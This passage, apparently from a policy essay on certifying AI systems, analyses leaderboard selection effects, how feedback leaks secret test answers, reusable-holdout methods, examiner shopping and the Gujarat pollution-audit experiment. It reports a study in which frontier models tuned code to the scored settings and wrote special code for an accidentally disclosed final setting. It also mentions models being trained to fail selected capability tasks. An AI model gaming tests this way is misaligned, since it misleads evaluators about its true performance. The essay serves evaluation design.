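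Arena also gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. In their experiment, Singh, Nan and colleagues collected 5.9% of the available prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. They then trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that trial runs can give a developer training data as well as a choice of scores.

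### Why 27 variants count as fewer tries

Variants of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, so a test that happens to contain few of those tasks raises all their scores together. A developer therefore benefits less from luck by testing many variants than by testing many unrelated systems. If 27 copies give the same answers to the same tasks, they all get the same score, and the developer gains nothing from the extra 26. On Arena, two identical copies could get different scores because each copy faces different users.

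Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out how much the resemblance matters on a fixed benchmark. They compare a developer's best variant with a rival model and measure its lead, z, in standard errors. Suppose that all k variants are exactly as good as the rival, and that the leads of any two variants have correlation r. The chance that the best one shows a lead greater than z is the average of

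1 − Φ((z − √r × H)/√(1 − r))ᵏ

over all values of H. Here H is the luck that all the variants share, which follows a standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from such a curve falls below x. For any given value of H, the remaining luck is independent, so the kth power is the chance that every variant stays below z.

The table uses 27 variants, the number Meta tested on Arena. Yang and Chen assume that each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's, in which case r equals the correlation between one variant's score and another's. The last column applies the same formula to 27 variants of the weak customer-service system, all tested on the same 100 tasks.

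| Correlation between variants | Equivalent number of independent tries | Lead needed for significance at the 5% level | Chance that at least one weak variant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 2.90 | 94% |
| 0.42 | 18.5 | 2.77 | 62% |
| 0.56 | 14.0 | 2.68 | 52% |
| 0.71 | 9.2 | 2.54 | 41% |
| 0.86 | 4.8 | 2.31 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 10% |

In these scenarios, the 27 variants therefore count as roughly 5 to 19 independent tries. An examiner that treated them as 27 independent tries would be too strict with a good system. But even at a correlation of 0.86, private selection nearly triples the weak system's chance of having a variant that passes.

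The correlation is hard to measure. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small language model and tested them on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 general-knowledge questions and one with 1,319 mathematics problems. The variants' results had a correlation of about 0.9 across all the questions, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave the two benchmarks equal weight, and luck affects a small benchmark more than a large one. The mathematics problems accounted for 91% of the random variation in the overall score, and the variants' results were less alike on those problems.

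The correlation rose again, to 0.92, when Yang and Chen also treated the choice of general-knowledge subjects as random. An examiner therefore has to specify what might change in another draw of the test, then measure the correlation of the score that decides the certificate.

### What an outsider cannot know

An outsider sees the winner's score but usually doesn't know how many variants the developer tried or how similar they were. For each possible minimum correlation between variants, Yang and Chen therefore calculate the largest number of hidden variants that would still leave the published lead statistically significant. They call the result a sensitivity curve.

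For example, the top model on the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. After allowing for errors in the estimated inputs, Yang and Chen find that this lead supports a claim of superiority with up to eight hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, and with up to 30 if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.86. Supporting the claim with 27 variants would require a minimum correlation of about 0.85, but the highest they measured among comparable public model families was 0.79. These figures do not estimate how many variants the developer actually tried.

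Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that a model on the leaderboard was better than a rival just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to support the claim even if the developer had tested only one model, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Private selection could therefore change the verdict on only three claims. If a certification test is too short to separate neighbouring systems, the regime should lengthen it before trying to correct for hidden variants.

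The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. The guarantee no longer applies if the developer used each result to design the next variant. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the set in advance, but note that a declared number does not prove that the developer kept to the plan. A certifier can check this by requiring access to the developer's test logs.

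### How feedback leaks a secret test

A developer can learn most of the answers to a secret test without seeing them. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions on a subject the developer knows nothing about. The developer submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns only whether each scored above or below half. It then reverses every answer on the low-scoring sheets and, for each question, picks the most common answer across all the sheets. The resulting sheet gets about 79% right on average, or about 94% when starting with 400 random sheets, but the developer would still average 50% on new questions.

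The trick works because a sheet that scores above half is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on each question. One such hint is nearly worthless, but hundreds of them combined are useful. Each hint is weaker on a test with more questions, so the developer needs more submissions to get the same effect.

Automated development can exploit feedback even if nobody intends to cheat. In Gallego's (2026) *Gaming Without an Attacker*, three frontier models wrote programs for graphics chips. After each attempt, the model received its program's speed under several test settings, and the loop kept the new program only if its score improved. Gallego then ran the final program once under a setting not used in the search. Of 53 clear improvements on the test settings, 16 did not carry over to this new setting.

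Two of the 16 had an innocent explanation, since the hardware left no room for a speedup under the new setting. In most of the others, the model had tuned the program for the settings it was scored on. One program by Claude Opus 4.7 ran eight times as fast as the original under those settings but 10% slower under the new one.

For three tasks, the written instructions had accidentally revealed the final setting, and some models wrote special code for it and passed. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the experiment, the models no longer wrote that special code. A final check has to be hard to guess as well as secret. In customer service, for example, the final tasks could include a new product line with its own refund rules.

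### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder in 2015 for leaderboards that reuse one secret test. It gives a new score only after a clear improvement:

1. Before the competition, the organiser chooses a step size, such as 2 percentage points.
2. It scores each submission on the secret test.
3. If the score beats the last published record by more than the step, the organiser publishes it as the new record, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
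4. Otherwise, it shows the old record again.

With a step of 2 points and a secret test of 500 tasks, six submissions might go as follows:

| Submission | Secret score | Score it must exceed | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% | None | 84% |
| 2 | 85.4% | 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 86% | 84% |
| 4 | 86.6% | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 87.8% | 88% | 86% |
| 6 | 90.4% | 88% | 90% |

The developer can't tell that its second submission was better than its third. Someone who submits random answer sheets would rarely beat the record by the full step, so nearly every reply would be the same. The published record can also rise at most 50 times between 0% and 100%, which limits what any number of submissions can reveal. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) explains that the Ladder needs a test of about the same size as if developers had fixed all their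 submissions in advance. The size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, and that logarithm doubles when 100 submissions become 10,000.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors also published in 2015, uses a second set of tasks that the developer can study freely. For each submission, the examiner compares the scores on the open and secret sets. If they are close, it reports the open score, which the developer could have calculated itself. Otherwise, it reports the secret score with a little random noise added. The examiner also adds noise to the comparison and stops answering after a fixed number of large gaps.

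Suppose the examiner treats a gap of more than about 3 points as large. If a system scores 93% on the open tasks and 92% on the secret ones, the examiner reports 93% to the developer. If it scores 93% and 86%, the examiner reports a figure near 86%, and the developer learns that its latest improvement works only on the open tasks. This helps the developer make repairs, and it learns little about the secret set as long as the two scores agree.

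### Why detailed scores need a larger test

A buyer may want separate scores for refunds, complaints and speed, but the developer can learn more about the secret tasks from them. Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard where users choose how to weight several criteria and see the best result so far under that weighting.

Suppose three systems score 95%, 90% and 80% on refunds, and 80%, 90% and 95% on complaints. With equal weights, their averages are 87.5%, 90% and 87.5%, so the third system sets no record and the Ladder would reveal nothing new about it. But it is the best so far for a user who cares only about complaints. Each additional weighting gives submissions another chance to set a record and reveal new information.

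Allouah and Duchi prove how large the secret test has to be in the worst case, for a fixed accuracy, with k submissions and d criteria. If d stays fixed, the required size grows in proportion to log k. Once d reaches a constant multiple of log k, the size grows in proportion to √k. Between these two cases, the extra size needed rises exponentially with d. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Naming only the winner under each weighting, without any score, does not avoid the √k growth.

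Limiting the choice of weightings helps a great deal. If the examiner reports only the best result so far on each criterion, the √k growth occurs only when the number of criteria is comparable to the number of submissions. This works only if the examiner withholds each system's full set of scores, because anyone who has them can calculate the result under any weighting.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker picked two existing models and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two models. It kept the routers that did well according to the published feedback, then built a final router that sent each question to the model most of them had chosen. Allouah and Duchi checked whether a final router that came first on the reused questions also came first on a separate set.

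| Feedback | Attacks that came first only on the reused questions | Typical large error in the published record |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, only when it sets a record | 48.5% | 4.1 points |
| Scores on each task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them | 95.2% | 8.4 points |

These figures are averages over the four benchmarks, and the last column gives the error that one attack in ten exceeded. No final router came first on the separate questions in any trial. On one benchmark, publishing only improvements of more than half a point cut the rate of false winners to 8.4% with overall scores, but only to 66.8% with task scores. Raising this threshold also hides more real improvements.

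The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than a certifier would allow. Ordinary development may also do much less harm than a deliberate attack. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions, which found little evidence of severe overfitting from reused tests. They leave open whether this holds when developers follow many detailed scores. Developers have more to gain from certification than from most competitions, so a certification regime should not rely on them behaving as the competitors did.

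### How much to tell a developer that fails

The safest feedback for an examiner to give a failed developer is only that it failed. A developer that stops once it passes will have received the same feedback after every earlier attempt, so it could have planned its whole series of submissions in advance. Adapting to the feedback therefore gives it no extra advantage, even if the examiner reuses the same secret tasks.

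The protection weakens as soon as there is more than one kind of fail. Suppose a developer gets five attempts at the same 400 secret tasks, with a pass mark of 90%, and none of its systems has a true success rate above 85%. Each such system, chosen without knowledge of the tasks, passes at most about 0.22% of the time. If the examiner reports one of two bands after a failure, such as "near" and "far", the developer can plan a different next submission for each. Its plan then covers up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 systems. Multiplying the number of planned systems by 0.22% gives an upper limit on the chance of a false pass:

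| Report after each failure | Systems the plan can cover | Upper limit on the chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail" only | 5 | 1.1% |
| One of two bands | 31 | 7% |
| One of three bands | 121 | 27% |
| Pass or fail on each of ten topics | Over a trillion | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and most developers would come nowhere near them. Still, the table shows why scores need to be rounded coarsely if the tasks are to stay in use. Even rounding to the nearest five points could easily create four or five bands among failed systems.

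A developer that hears only "fail" doesn't know whether to change one instruction or retrain the model, and may waste months or make random changes. The examiner can help without weakening the official test by giving the developer a separate diagnostic set, drawn from the same kinds of request, with every answer and error visible. The developer may study these tasks as much as it likes, because none of them count toward the official result.

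The diagnostic set should be larger than the official test. If a test has ten tasks on each of ten topics, a system with an 85% success rate on every topic has a 40% chance of failing four or more tasks on at least one topic. A developer that tried to fix its system's lowest-scoring topic would often be responding to chance. With 100 diagnostic tasks per topic, a real weakness would be much easier to see.

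If new tasks are cheap, the examiner can retire the official ones after each attempt and give the developer the complete record. At $50 a task, replacing 400 customer-service tasks costs $20,000, which is little compared with the $5 million application in the earlier example. The examiner has to retire the tasks for every developer, because a failed applicant could otherwise sell them to the next one. Replacing tasks is more expensive when experts have spent months building each one, as they may for a simulated computer network. The examiner may have to keep using those tasks for years and tell developers only whether they passed or failed each attempt.

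Delaying a report can keep the developer from using the information on the same tasks, though the developer still learns just as much from it. The examiner could announce only a pass or fail at first and release the details when it retires the task set at the end of the quarter. A developer that needs to repair its system sooner can use the diagnostic set.

Trial runs on the examiner's own practice service are easy to register, because the service can log every system and score automatically. Runs on the developer's computers are harder to count. The regime could require the developer to record the number of candidates and its selection method before comparing them. Auditors with access to its logs could then check a sample. For a competence certificate, such records are mainly a safeguard in case the official tasks have leaked, because the number of variants the developer tried matters little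 if the final tasks are fresh.

A competence regime should therefore focus on a final task set that has not influenced any earlier choice. The developer freezes one system, the examiner scores it once on those tasks, and only that score counts. Any later attempt on fresh tasks is a declared retake with its own share of the error budget.

Fresh tasks do not solve the problem on a dangerous-capability test, because one credible high result should count even if it came from a private run. Developers should therefore have to disclose every relevant trial run, including runs on variants they did not submit, and auditors should check that they have.

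Detailed feedback also carries a different risk here, because a developer that knows which tasks revealed the ability can train the model to fail on those tasks alone. The examiner should describe the ability and how serious it is, but keep the tasks secret. If the examiner finds a working way around the safeguards, however, it should give the developer the full details so that the developer can protect the public. When the examiner retests the repaired safeguards, it should look for other ways around them, since blocking the reported one is only weak evidence that the safeguards work.

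## Who chooses and pays the examiner

In every audit market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of when they wrote *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the audited party hired the auditor directly. An AI developer that chooses its examiner can go to another if the first refuses certification, and the second may be equally strict or more lenient.

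Suppose five equally strict examiners each test the weak customer-service system on their own set of 100 tasks and do not tell one another about refusals. The system has a 10% chance of passing each examiner's test, so its chance of getting at least one certificate is 41%, the same as for five attempts with a single examiner. A limit on retakes does little if each examiner counts only its own tests. If each of the five allows four attempts, the developer has twenty, and the chance rises to 88%. A shared register prevents this because all attempts then count against one error budget.

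A lenient examiner helps the developer much more. If one of the five examiners uses the easier version of the test, on which the weak system succeeds 92% of the time, the system has an 82% chance of passing on its first visit there. If it passes, the register would show a single, successful attempt. To deal with leniency, a regime has to check the examiner's work or stop the developer from choosing the examiner.

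### How much leniency buyers will accept

A developer that wants to persuade buyers can't simply go to the most lenient examiner, because buyers may ignore that examiner's certificate. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this constraint. In the model, the owner of a technology first chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they favour the owner's interests over the quality that users get. The chosen certifier studies the technology and either endorses it or refuses, and may also demand changes, such as a lower price. Users then decide whether to adopt the technology.

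For example, suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a developer picks its examiner before it knows how good its system is. Buyers adopt a certified system only if certified systems average at least 70. An examiner that passes everything above 40 just meets this condition, because the systems it passes average 70, and the developer has a 60% chance of passing. An examiner with a threshold of 60 would certify systems averaging 80, but the developer's chance would drop to 40%, so choosing it makes sense only if buyers will pay more for its certificate. An examiner with a threshold of 20 would pass 80% of systems, but buyers would ignore its certificate because those systems average only 60.

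*Certifying New Technologies*, an earlier paper by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005), states more generally that a standard-setting body is an effective certifier if and only if it gives enough weight to users' interests.

If the developer's product has other attractions, such as a low price, buyers may accept an average quality of 60, and the developer can then use the examiner with the threshold of 20. Lerner and Tirole find the same pattern in their model, where more attractive technologies go to friendlier certifiers and come with fewer concessions to users. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole likewise report that real standard-setting bodies that were friendlier to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them and tended to attract better standards. So a developer's choice of a friendly examiner is not in itself evidence of a weak product.

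In Lerner and Tirole's model, regulators have little reason to intervene, because regulation cannot improve on private choices when a technology is only mildly attractive, and partial regulation lowers social welfare when the technology is attractive. But users in the model can judge how friendly each certifier is, and they bear the consequences of adopting a poor product. An insurer that buys claims-handling software comes fairly close to that description.

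Two features of high-stakes AI certification weaken the conclusion. First, if a law accepts a certificate from any approved examiner, the developer needs only the permission, whether or not anyone finds the certificate convincing. In the example, the developer would then look for the approved examiner with the lowest threshold. Second, the people at risk from dangerous capabilities are mostly outsiders who never chose the product, so they cannot punish a lenient examiner by refusing to buy it.

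### Hidden refusals and the best of several opinions

Examiners may also offer certificates of different grades. Suppose one examiner requires 94 successes out of 100 and another requires 90, and neither publishes refusals. A developer has good reason to try the stricter examiner first and go to the other if it fails.

If 100 strong and 100 weak systems do this, about 77 strong systems and at most one weak one get the higher certificate. The rest go to the ordinary examiner, which passes about 23 strong systems and 10 weak ones. Around 30% of its certificates are then false passes, compared with 9% if every system had gone to it directly. The rate rises, even though the examiner is as strict as before, because a smaller share of its applicants are strong.

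Farhi, Lerner and Tirole studied this kind of sequence in a 2013 paper on tiered certification. Sellers in their model want a chance at a high rating but fear the stigma of rejection. Under some conditions, they apply first to a demanding certifier that doesn't disclose refusals, then to a less demanding one if refused.

Publishing refusals would let buyers see whether a system with an ordinary certificate was refused the higher grade or never applied for it. But a cautious developer with a good system may then avoid the demanding examiner, because a public failure would hurt it more than the higher grade would help. Keeping refusals private is reasonable when the higher grade is optional, but much harder to justify when a developer needs the certificate to sell or release a system. Other examiners should know about every refusal, whether or not it is published. To limit the stigma, the regime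 can publish the score and test version with each refusal, so that readers can distinguish a near miss on a hard test from a bad failure.

Shopping can inflate results even when no examiner is lenient, as Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argued about credit ratings in 2009. In their model, the issuer of a security sees several honest ratings and discloses only the most favourable, and investors do not account for this selection. Simple securities get similar ratings from every agency, so the issuer gains little from shopping. Ratings of complex securities differ, and the published ones are too high on average. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

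The highest of five honest examiners' scores for the weak customer-service system averages about 89, which is inflated much as scores from private trial runs are. This inflation would almost disappear if all five examiners used the same tasks and harness. AI systems resemble the complex securities more than the simple ones, since changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. A common test version therefore limits examiner shopping even if developers can still choose their examiner.

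### When reputation keeps an examiner strict

An examiner can lose business if people discover that it certifies bad systems. Suppose it keeps a client worth $1 million by passing a system it should fail, and would lose $20 million in future business if anyone exposed the false pass. Leniency then loses money on average if the chance of exposure is above 5%. If the client is worth $10 million, the chance has to be above 50%. Concern for reputation therefore deters false passes best when no single client provides much of the examiner's income.

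Even then, the examiner must have clients who value a reputation for strictness. Car owners generally don't want a strict emissions test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities and found that facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. In such a market, a reputation for leniency attracts customers.

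The data set is large enough that the pattern is unlikely to be noise, but Bennett and colleagues found an association and did not test a remedy. They argue that competition is especially likely to lead firms to break rules for their customers when the firms cannot compete on price. A regime that sets one fee for every examiner but lets developers choose among them could therefore push examiners to compete on leniency.

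Voluntary certificates can also attract the wrong applicants. Benjamin Edelman used a separate database of site safety to compare websites carrying privacy and trust seals with other sites. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. When an examiner checks little, a seal is most useful to the sites that visitors have reason to distrust. This study did not test a remedy either, but it suggests that comparing the later records of certified and uncertified products would be an inexpensive way to check any certifier.

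Credit ratings suggest that an examiner's judgment can suffer when clients pay for a result they intend to show to others. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

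In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings upfront. An agency then gets its fee even if the client dislikes the rating. But the client still decides which agency gets the next contract, so most of the pressure to give favorable ratings remains.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on changing who selects and pays an examiner comes from industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases.

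The scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants told Duflo and colleagues that they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. The average reported price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

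The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants in the new system for two years and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
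3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

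| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but 59% exceeded it in independent readings. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported far more readings just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the colleges found.

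Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Within the same firm, reports for plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The improvement therefore came from auditors behaving differently when the plant no longer chose or paid them, not from picking more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. A few very dirty plants strongly affect that average, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cleaned up most, probably because an accurate report could lead the regulator to close them or cut their power. The regulator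 reserves these penalties mainly for extreme cases. It imposed them more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit.

Gujarat later adopted much of the system. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations and supported the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the match, and that industry pays a fixed fee.

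### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-examination together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own, and their reasoning shows the weakness of each.

| Remedy used alone | What could still go wrong |
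|---|---|
| Random assignment | If plants negotiate the fee, it may be too low to cover the work |
| A higher fee from a central pool | Auditors can keep the extra money, or return it to the plant, without reporting more accurately |
| Re-examination | Plants still seek out auditors with a reputation for leniency |

The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made reports more truthful, but the comparison depends on assumptions about the trend, and something else could have changed at the same time.

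The evidence on re-examination alone is weaker. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, where they had previously had no reason to expect checks. Duflo and colleagues call this finding tentative. They also rule out higher income alone as the reason auditors became more honest, since it would have improved their work under both systems.

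A designer who copies only the cheapest part of the package therefore can't count on an 80% reduction in false passes. The full package need not be expensive. A tentative estimate in the study puts the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though both figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the re-examiners could eventually begin to collude with the auditors.

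### The case for letting examiners compete

A regime with only one examiner would avoid examiner shopping but depend on that examiner's skill and honesty. If a developer gains influence over the examiner, no other examiner can expose the problem. A sole examiner may also be slow, and it has little reason to improve its tests. No single organisation is likely to be best at testing biological knowledge, hacking ability and medical advice.

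Several examiners can also find more problems than a single examiner, but this depends on how their results are combined. Suppose two examiners use different methods and each independently has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability. If any credible finding counts, together they have an 84% chance of detecting it. But if the developer needs clearance from only one of them and can hide the other's result, a dangerous model has a 64% chance of getting through.

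Examiners' incentives also depend on who appoints them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared audit arrangements in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They describe auditors chosen by the audited company as a flexible source of capacity, but lenient because they want to be chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body also want another contract, but they get it by doing good work. Public appointment takes longer to arrange, and the auditors may still have conflicts of interest, for example if they also consult for the industry.

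Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI, particularly those that need access to a model's internals. They think private examiners under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits, and tests that only send prompts to a model. Their case studies describe how existing regimes divide this work but do not measure how well each regime performs. The recommendation rests largely on the reasonable assumption that independence matters more when failures harm outsiders and claims are hard to verify.

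If a regulator chose the examiners, they could still compete for work, which would keep many of the advantages of a market. The regulator could give more work to examiners who find real problems, finish on time and reach conclusions that later evidence supports. An insurer could also choose the examiners, since it pays when a bad system passes.

### Applying the remedies to frontier AI

Random assignment works less well with only a handful of examiners. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for hacking ability, a developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing its favourite. If it may reject the first assignment without giving a reason, the chance rises to two in three. A regime should therefore allow a rejection only for a documented conflict of interest. A developer can also build good relations with every examiner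 when there are so few.

Frequent reassignment would also be wasteful, because an examiner may need months to set up secure access and learn how a developer's models work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive. In AI, a term of two or three years followed by compulsory rotation seems a reasonable compromise, because the examiner knows from the start that it cannot win a longer term by pleasing the developer.

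Access is a bigger obstacle. A developer that cannot choose its examiner can still answer a friendly one quickly and a strict one slowly. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of plants in the new system did not submit one in each of the two years. Some of them disputed that the rule applied to them. Random assignment did not raise the filing rate. An AI regime has to specify the access every examiner gets and withhold the certificate until the developer provides it. Voluntary testing cannot enforce this, because a developer that dislikes its assigned examiner can leave.

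Central payment is easier to copy. At the upper estimate of $600,000 for a limited audit, ten examinations a year would cost $6 million, which a levy on the largest developers could easily cover. The fee has to cover the work required. On a dangerous-capability test, a flat fee would also reward an examiner for stopping early, so the regime should pay for time spent on elicitation and require a minimum amount of it. Central payment doesn't remove an examiner's other links with developers, such as research contracts, free computing or hopes of future employment, so the regime needs separate limits on those.

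Published evaluation reports currently disclose little about who chooses and pays the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier AI from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and others by outside organisations. The category covering how evaluators were selected and paid averaged 0.15 out of 2, the lowest of the nine categories. Seventeen reports gave no information on it, and the other three gave only the minimum. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score does not show that an evaluator was biased, but it does mean that readers lack the information to judge conflicts of interest.

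Re-examination is in one way easier for AI than for pollution, because a frozen model stays the same while a plant's emissions may change in the days between two visits. A second examiner can also rerun the original tasks and read the original logs. If the first examiner recorded a success that the logs don't support, the error will be obvious.

Comparing scores from fresh tasks is less decisive. If two honest examiners each give 100 new tasks to a system that succeeds on 90% of such tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about four points, so a five-point gap on one system proves little. Across 25 systems, the standard error of the average gap falls below one point, and an examiner that is consistently three points too generous would stand out, but an examiner that sees only four systems a year would not. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could therefore work in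 a large market, such as certificates for customer-service systems, but would mostly reward luck among examiners of frontier developers.

A bonus for agreement would do harm on a dangerous-capability test, because two examiners who both put in little effort would agree that the model is harmless. It would be better to reward an examiner for finding credible abilities that the other missed. A public body could also occasionally submit a model with a known hidden ability and see whether the examiner reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices.

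The size of the clients may be the hardest difference to overcome. In the earlier example, leniency towards one client earned an examiner $1 million and exposure cost it $20 million. If the regime re-examines a random 20% of certificates and detects nine in ten false passes, the chance of exposure is 18%. The expected loss of $3.6 million is enough to deter that examiner, but not one whose leniency keeps a $10 million client. In a market with so few developers, the regime should re-examine every high-stakes certificate or prevent developers from taking their business elsewhere.

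### A simulation of a captured evaluator

A regulator could hardly repeat the Gujarat experiment on frontier AI, because there are so few developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to explore some of the same questions. The simulation has six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, developers divide their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers and investors respond. The main decisions come either from fixed rules or from a language model playing each organisation.

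In the version with a captured evaluator, that evaluator is a company that depends on the developers for revenue. Developers can pay for extra submissions and keep their best score, with a cap of ten per round in the runs that use a language model. Those that pay also get early information about how new benchmarks assign credit. Some can spend a parent company's money on submissions.

| Change when the evaluator is captured | 30 runs with fixed rules | 2 runs with a language model |
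|---|---|---|
| Market concentration, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Up 0.041 | Down 0.029 |
| Gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction | Not reported for this comparison | Up 0.010 |

The two methods give different results on whether capture concentrates the market. Even with 30 runs, the increase in concentration could easily be chance (p is about 0.20), and Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established. The gap between scores and satisfaction widened in both language-model runs, by 0.011 and 0.008, as one would expect when developers publish their best result. In those runs, one developer gained an average of eight percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety.

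Two runs are far too few to support a design decision. The capture scenario also changes several things at once, so its results, like those from Gujarat, cannot show which change matters. Dave and colleagues chose some settings to make the effect easier to see, including the strength of the early information and the lack of a delay in publishing scores. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it does not predict how any real market would behave. It also leaves out the main subject of the models and field studies above, because it has only one evaluator, whose record does not affect how much anyone trusts its scores. Developers therefore cannot shop for a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator cannot earn a better reputation by being strict.

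## How current AI laws and proposals assign the examiner

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once plants no longer chose and paid them. Most American AI laws and bills still let developers choose and pay their auditors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026; CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a register that every auditor checking AI controls for compliance with state law will have to join. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies instead and gives them stricter duties after a refusal.

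| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) | Notified body (EU AI Act, Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | The audited company | The audited company | The developer, except for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
| Who pays it | The audited company | The audited company, at market rates that do not depend on the result | The developer |
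| Who approves it | California's Government Operations Agency | The same agency | A national authority |
| Who can remove it | The agency, after a warning and a chance to fix or contest the problem | The agency, under procedures it has yet to write | The national authority |
| Who must hear of a bad result | The audited company | The audited company | The developer, the national authority and the other notified bodies |
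| What a good result earns | Nothing under this law | Some weight in a lawsuit | Permission to sell the system in the EU |

### California's two laws

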